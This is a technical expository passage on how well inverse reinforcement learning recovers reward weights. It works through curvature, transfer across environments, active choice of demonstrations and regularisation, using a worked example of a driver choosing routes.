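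Let c be the smallest residual that a change of weights of length one can cause, once the overall scale of the cost is fixed. If the estimate M̂ differs from M by less than c, then

$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2}{c - \lVert \hat M - M\rVert}\;\bigl\lVert (\hat M - M)\,\theta \bigr\rVert .$$

Suppose the true weights have length one and the error in M is at most 0.01. When c is 1, the bound on the weight error is about 0.02. When c is 0.02, the bound is 2, which is larger than the weights themselves. When c is 0.01 or less, there is no guarantee.

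The curvature of half the squared residual in the flattest direction is c², so c corresponds to the square root of an eigenvalue λ, and dividing by c is much like dividing by √λ in a standard error. If there are fewer control inputs than state variables, some changes to the running cost and the cost of the final state cancel out and leave the behaviour unchanged, which corresponds to exact flatness. Yu and Ni remove this ambiguity by assuming that the two costs are proportional, with a known ratio.

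The experiments use a chain of two masses connected by springs and a chain of six. The table shows the median relative error in the cost weights over 30 simulated data sets, with moderate measurement noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels).

| System | 30 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Two masses | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Six masses | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The errors are 3.9 and 4.6 times smaller in the last column. They would be 5.8 times smaller if they fell as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. Smoothing and regularisation may account for the difference, because they introduce errors that more data don't average out.

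Another comparison used the six-mass chain with 1,200 demonstrations and more noise. A standard method that first identifies the system and then its cost had a median error of 15.5 per cent in the cost weights. This fell to 10.0 per cent when the standard method's cost estimation used the same assumptions and settings as Yu and Ni's method, with the demonstrations and the estimate of the system unchanged. Yu and Ni's method had an error of 5.4 per cent. The accuracy of the weights therefore depended partly on how the researchers set up the cost estimation, which an error bar based only on the demonstrations would not show.

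### Standard errors in route choice

Recursive logit, a transport model in which drivers face a random shock at every junction, gives routes the same probabilities as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Transport researchers fit its coefficients by maximum likelihood, as *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations* (2022) describes. The standard errors of these coefficients are therefore standard errors of reward weights, and they provide direct evidence about the maximum-entropy likelihood.

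*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) fits models to 100 paths simulated from a known utility with three attributes: the length of a road, whether it has a traffic signal, and a constant for each road. The fitted models include up to two extra attributes that played no part in generating the paths. These are a penalty for junctions with many options and link size, which depends on the traffic expected on a road.

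Only length and traffic signals had consistently significant coefficients. The coefficient of link size was positive in some versions of the model and negative in others. This is weak evidence of collinearity, because the estimate of a weight can easily have either sign when the true value is zero. Better evidence is that the two irrelevant attributes took over some of the explanatory power of length and signals in some versions. Attributes uncorrelated with length and signals would have taken over little of it. The well-supported coefficients were more stable. For example, one set of estimates for road length ranges from −2.02 to −2.39, depending on the other attributes in the model.

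The same paper also fits a model to over 37,000 recorded choices between roads in a real network. The data may be less informative than that count suggests, because C sums the information from every junction on a trip, and a junction with only one sensible turn adds almost nothing.

Route-choice researchers worry about another kind of correlation, which is easy to confuse with collinear features. Routes that share a stretch of road also share whatever the features leave out, such as scenery or potholes. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) explains that this makes the random parts of their utilities correlated, and that ignoring the correlation harms both the predictions and the interpretation of the coefficients. Recursive logit assumes independent shocks, so this correlation violates the model. The estimates can then converge to the wrong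 values however many trips there are, and C⁻¹/m doesn't include this error.

#### Questions that don't need the weights

Some questions about a driver's preferences have precise answers even though the individual weights don't. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that replacing the unknown reward with the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities still gives the right differences in value between policies. This works for a driver on fixed roads because the logarithms of her turn probabilities along a route add up to log P(ζ), which is the route's reward minus log Z. Since log Z is the same for every route, it cancels when we compare two of them.

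They use this to construct confidence intervals for such differences without first determining the reward, and without assuming that it is a weighted sum of known features. Their method also applies to the value an agent would achieve if some of its actions became unavailable.

The trip to the station shows how much this can help. The reward difference between long and short routes is 2u, and the difference between main roads and back streets is 0.2w. With 100 trips split evenly, both differences have a standard error of 0.2. The imprecision in w appears only when we convert rewards into weights, because we divide the first difference by 2 to get u and the second by 0.2 to get w.

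## Predictions in new environments and ways to add curvature

A weight error along a flat direction barely changes the behaviour that the model predicts. Because the model is fitted to predict behaviour, the error can seem harmless and flat directions can seem safe to ignore.

The first premise is true on the roads where the demonstrations took place but can fail elsewhere. A direction is nearly flat when its features rise and fall together across the available routes, and those features can vary separately across a different set of routes.

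### From the station to the swimming pool

In 100 trips to the station, the driver used main roads 55 times. This gave an estimate of 1.00 for w, the difference between her two weights, with a standard error of 1.0. Suppose she now starts driving to a swimming pool. The ring road takes 6 kilometres and 4 minutes, and the way through the centre takes 4 kilometres and 6 minutes. These two routes differ ten times as much as main roads and back streets do on the way to the station, so the gap in reward between them is 2w instead of 0.2w, and

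$$P(\text{ring road}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2w}}.$$

| w | Main roads to the station | Ring road to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 45% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 88% |
| 2 | 60% | 98% |
| 3 | 65% | 99.8% |

Values of w within one standard error of the estimate range from 0 to 2. Over this range, the prediction for the station changes by ten percentage points, while the prediction for the pool goes from 50% to near certainty. If the true w is 1 and we predict with w = 0, we lose 0.005 nats per trip to the station and 0.33 nats per trip to the pool.

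A small weight error δ increases the prediction loss by about ½δᵀCδ nats per trip, where C is the curvature of the environment in which we predict. The fast error rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 uses the curvature of the environment where the demonstrations were collected, so it applies to the station but not the pool. At zero weights, the same squared error along (1, −1) adds 100 times as much loss at the pool as at the station. An error in u, the sum of the weights, doesn't affect predictions at the pool, because kilometres and minutes add up to ten on both routes there.

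The second premise, that prediction is the goal, is often true, but it doesn't help the argument much. Someone who only wants to predict a driver's trips to the station could count how often she takes each route, without inferring a reward. People usually infer a reward because something is about to change. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique that people's decision rules depend on the economic policy they live under, so a model fitted under one policy can fail under another. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effect depends on how much investors want to trade. Some people also want the weights themselves. A transport planner may ask how many extra kilometres a driver would accept to save a minute,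 which depends on the ratio of the time and distance weights.

A weight error is harmless for uses that don't depend on it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how uninformative the data are for a given use. Their measure is the smallest worst-case loss possible for any choice made for that use, where the worst case is taken over all the rewards that fit the data.

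Suppose we know only that w lies between −1 and 3, and a navigation app has to recommend a route. For a trip to the pool, recommending the ring road loses 2 units of reward if w is −1, and recommending the centre loses 6 if w is 3. Recommending the ring road three times in four minimises the worst-case expected loss, which is then 1.5. For a trip to the station, the same calculation gives 0.15, a tenth as much, even though the uncertainty about w is the same.

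### When several environments determine the reward

Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments determine a reward up to a constant. In one environment, the policy determines a reward only once we choose a value function. If the same reward has to explain behaviour in two environments, the two formulas for it must agree for every state and action. With S states and A actions, setting them equal eliminates the reward and leaves S × A linear equations in 2S unknowns, which are the values of the two value functions at each state.

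Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test by writing the equations as a matrix and computing its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2S − 1. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. In a grid world with 100 squares, an agent that slips at random 20 per cent of the time and one that slips 40 per cent of the time differed enough to pass the test. Another version covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which are easier to determine because they have fewer unknowns.

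No number of environments is enough to determine the reward fully if part of the state evolves on its own, as rain does on the driver's commute. Rolland and colleagues show this in a model of a firm whose 400 states combine 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, which follows its own random path. Two versions of the firm with different amounts of randomness gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the same two versions determined all three weights exactly.

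It can be possible to predict behaviour in a third environment without determining the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the first two environments gives the right behaviour in the third if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. The firm example meets this condition. Its two versions are enough to predict behaviour in a third version that has much more randomness, even though the unrestricted reward remains undetermined. A grid world with random wind also meets the condition. Demonstrations under four different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under any other, and demonstrations under additional distributions revealed nothing new about the reward.

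All these theorems assume that we know the experts' choice probabilities exactly. If we did, the trips to the station would be enough, since no combination of kilometres and minutes is exactly flat there. With a finite number of trips, how well we can recover the reward depends on how far the equations are from losing rank. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of their result depends on the ratio of the largest to the second smallest singular value of the system, which plays the same role as the condition number κ. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant.) Rolland and colleagues add that a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can make a matrix appear to have the required rank when it doesn't. They therefore require the second smallest singular value to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error.

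### Environments that are nearly the same

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly the yes-or-no test can fail. Their example has two states, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is random and doesn't depend on the agent's actions. In the second, the next state is random with different probabilities, and the agent's actions don't affect it except that one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by a small amount β.

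Suppose the learned reward has the wrong sign, giving −1 in state 1 instead of 1. In the first environment the agent acts at random under either reward, so the learned reward fits perfectly. In the second it fits almost perfectly if β is small, even though the rank test is satisfied for every β above zero. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay or leave at each step in state 1, and always returns from state 0. At a temperature of 1 and with their discount factor of 0.9, an agent with the true reward chooses to stay about 66 per cent of the time, and an agent with the learned reward about 36 per cent.

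The likelihood's curvature explains the failure. The advantage of one action over another in the second environment is proportional to β, so the curvature is proportional to β². Halving β therefore roughly quadruples the number of demonstrations we need to tell the two rewards apart.

The 2024 paper replaces the rank test with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour the same form a subspace. Two environments together leave undetermined only what their subspaces have in common, but if the subspaces nearly coincide, many other changes are almost invisible in both. Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is always zero here, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the second one, α, is what counts. Suppose each expert's behaviour falls short of optimal by at most ε under the learned reward. Then, in any new environment,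 the policy learned from that reward falls short under the true reward by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K \sin^2(\alpha/2)},$$

where K depends on the problem but not on the angle. If the angle shrinks from 90 to 10 degrees, the guarantee becomes 66 times weaker.

The constant K makes the guarantee very loose. With entropy regularisation, 1/K contains a factor that is exponential in the reward divided by the temperature. For rewards up to 1, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this factor alone is about 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case, but the dependence on the angle does carry over to ordinary problems. They tested this dependence in a grid world with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. A stronger wind increased the angle between the two environments, and the learned rewards were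 then closer to the true reward and worked better under a south wind.

The same paper also gives a bound for demonstrations from a single environment, which is the usual situation. The bound is the larger of two terms. The first shrinks as the learned reward fits the expert better. The second depends on the largest angle between the old and new environments, and more demonstrations from the old environment do not reduce it.

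### Adding curvature

Information from independent demonstrations adds, even if they took place in different environments. With m₁ trips in one environment and m₂ in another, the total curvature is

$$m_1 C_1 + m_2 C_2.$$

Neither term can be negative along any direction, so a direction stays nearly flat only if both environments contribute little curvature along it, and exactly flat only if it is flat in both.

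At zero weights, the station and the pool complement each other almost perfectly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.01 & -0.01 \\ -0.01 & 2.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the curvature matrices for one trip to the station and one to the pool gives a matrix with a condition number of 1.01. Neither set of trips would be good enough alone, because the station matrix has a condition number of 100 and the likelihood of the pool trips is exactly flat along (1, 1).

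A few trips to one destination can provide more information about w than many trips to another. When w is 1, each trip to the station provides 0.0099 units of information about w and each trip to the pool provides 0.42. Ten trips to the pool therefore provide 4.2 units, about four times the 0.99 from a hundred trips to the station. Adding those ten trips to the hundred reduces the standard error of w from 1.0 to 0.44, while adding another hundred trips to the station would reduce it only to 0.71.

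The advantage depends on w. If w is 3, she takes the ring road on 99.8 per cent of her trips to the pool, and a trip there provides barely more information than a trip to the station. As with the noisier driver, trips are most informative when she takes the less attractive route about one time in twelve.

Adding the curvatures also assumes that her weights are the same on both trips. If she hurries to catch a train but takes her time on the way to the pool, the combined estimate will look precise but describe neither trip accurately.

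### Choosing the next demonstration

Someone who chooses the environments for the demonstrations can control which directions gain curvature. One criterion is to maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the total curvature matrix, which raises the curvature in the flattest direction. Another is to maximise the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Changing the units of the features can change how environments rank by smallest eigenvalue, but not how they rank by determinant.

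For 100 trips with weights near zero, an almost even split between station and pool is best under both criteria. Compared with sending her to the station every time, this split reduces the standard error of w from 1.0 to 0.14 and raises that of u from 0.10 to 0.14.

Villin and colleagues choose one environment at a time. For each candidate, they compare its curvature in each direction with the total collected so far in that direction. The largest ratio is the candidate's information gain. After 100 trips to the station, again at zero weights, the gain is 0.01 for another station trip and 1 for a pool trip, so the next trip should be to the pool. The pool's gain then falls to 0.5 after one trip, 0.09 after ten, and 0.01 after 99.

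The same ratio also limits the learned reward's loss in a candidate environment. Once the estimate is reliable, this loss is at most the information gain times a bound on the squared weight error, measured with the total curvature collected so far. The rule therefore selects the environment where the guarantee for the current reward is weakest for the next demonstration.

Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss across the available environments then falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent directions the environments can determine together, not on the number of environments. If one environment is informative and 99 are redundant, going through them in turn wastes most of the demonstrations, while the active rule soon concentrates on the informative one. For environments outside the set, there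 is an extra error term from directions that are flat in every available environment. Better selection can't reduce this term; that requires a more varied set of environments.

#### Mazes and random environments

*Inferring Transferable Rewards* also tests the rule in simulation. In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. A learner that chose actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that took the mazes in turn and saw 100 demonstrations.

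In another experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each learner 100 demonstrations from ten random environments and tested it in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest loss of reward, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten environments were about equally different from one another, while in the second, some were similar and others were isolated.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
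|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Choice by regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, learned reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copied behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments all differ from one another by similar amounts, using more than one helps, but which ones are chosen hardly matters. The active rule does clearly better than using them in turn when some differ much more than others. The last two rows show a more surprising result: a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a policy that copied the expert's actions, although transfer is supposed to be the advantage of learning a reward. These experiments use a separate feature for each state and action, which leaves the likelihood flat in many directions in any one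 environment. A reward with a few well-chosen features would probably transfer better.

The experts in these tests followed the model exactly, and the learner knew their temperature. Villin and colleagues show that a demonstrator who departs from the model adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the behaviour is. They tested only environments small enough to solve exactly.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) introduces "choice by regret". The method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and looks for the environment where the best single policy would lose the most, on average, compared with a policy chosen knowing the true reward. In one example, a maze has three goals and the expert always walks to the nearest, so no number of demonstrations in a fixed maze reveals the other two. Moving the walls makes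 another goal the nearest.

The two approaches differ on mazes in which the expert can't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method tends to avoid them, because every policy does about equally badly there and regret is close to zero, and they count this as an advantage. The active rule of Villin and colleagues often picks them. An expert who wanders at random through an open maze with no reachable goal shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same, which is useful to know in every other maze. This argument depends on the expert behaving as the model predicts. A person in an unsolvable maze might give up or search systematically for a way out, and the method would then wrongly infer a preference for certain squares.

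#### Starting somewhere else

In Villin and colleagues' framework, an environment includes the distribution of starting states, so it can change even if the roads stay the same. Asking the driver to set off from a friend's house counts as a change if the routes from there help distinguish the effect of distance from that of travel time. A robotics lab can move an object before each demonstration, which takes far less effort than giving the demonstration.

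The part of a movement we observe also matters. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) study movements that minimise a weighted sum of costs. They use the observed part of a movement to build a matrix of linear equations, in which the unknowns are the weights and a vector that represents the unseen future. If the matrix's rank is one less than the number of unknowns, the weights are determined up to a common scale. Observing more of the movement tends to raise the rank. But a system resting at equilibrium satisfies the conditions for optimality without revealing anything about its costs, so recording it for longer doesn't help, and it has to start from a different state.

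### Penalties as artificial curvature

When no new demonstrations are available, a common remedy is a ridge penalty, which subtracts (a/2)‖θ‖² from the average log-likelihood. This adds a to every eigenvalue of the curvature. In the station trip example, setting a = 0.02 raises the eigenvalues from 2 and 0.02 to 2.02 and 0.04, so κ falls from 100 to about 50.

The penalty also multiplies the fitted component along each eigenvector by about λ/(λ + a). This factor is 0.99 in the steep direction and 0.5 in the flat one, so the estimate of w falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Its standard error also falls from 1.0 to 0.5, but because of the penalty rather than any extra information about the driver. With 100 trips, the penalty has the same effect on w as adding 100 imaginary trips split evenly between main roads and back streets. If we keep the penalty at 0.02 as the number of real trips grows, the number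 of imaginary trips grows in proportion, and w stays at half its proper value.

The penalty can still improve the estimate. If the true w is 1, it halves the expected squared error, from 1.0 to 0.5. If the true w is 3, it raises the error to 2.5. The break-even point is about 1.7, and we can't reliably tell from the trips to the station which side of it the true w is on. For the pool, the penalised estimate predicts the ring road on 73 per cent of trips instead of 88.

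Other assumptions work similarly. Shehab and colleagues report that, in several grid worlds, rewards selected to change rarely or use few features transferred better than those from existing methods. A good assumption can improve transfer, but the demonstrations that left the reward ambiguous can't confirm that the assumption is correct.

### Dropping or merging features

Removing one of two collinear features eliminates the flat direction by assumption. If we drop minutes, we assume the driver doesn't care about time, and if we add the two features together instead, we assume a kilometre and a minute bother her equally.

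Of the 100 trips to the station, 40 were long and 55 used main roads. Four models fit these trips about equally well but make different predictions for trips to the pool.

| Model | Weight per km | Weight per minute | Ring road to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | +0.40 | −0.60 | 88% |
| Kilometres only | −0.19 | – | 41% |
| Minutes only | – | −0.21 | 60% |
| Kilometres and minutes merged | −0.10 | −0.10 | 50% |

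The record is only about twice as probable under the first model as under the second, which fits worst. Any of the four models would be adequate for the station. A reader who saw only one of the three smaller models, with its small standard errors, would have no reason to doubt its prediction.

Merging is safe when the features vary together in every environment, as distances in kilometres and miles do. It is also reasonable if the model will only ever predict trips to the station. Otherwise, it is better to keep both features and collect demonstrations that separate them. Jin and colleagues take this approach to irrelevant features. Their candidate features may include some that play no part in the movement, and the weights of those features are estimated as zero if the rank is high enough.

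Observing the driver on ten trips to the pool would help a lot in telling the two models apart. If she took the ring road on nine of them, those trips would be about 200 times as probable under the model with both features as under the one with kilometres only.
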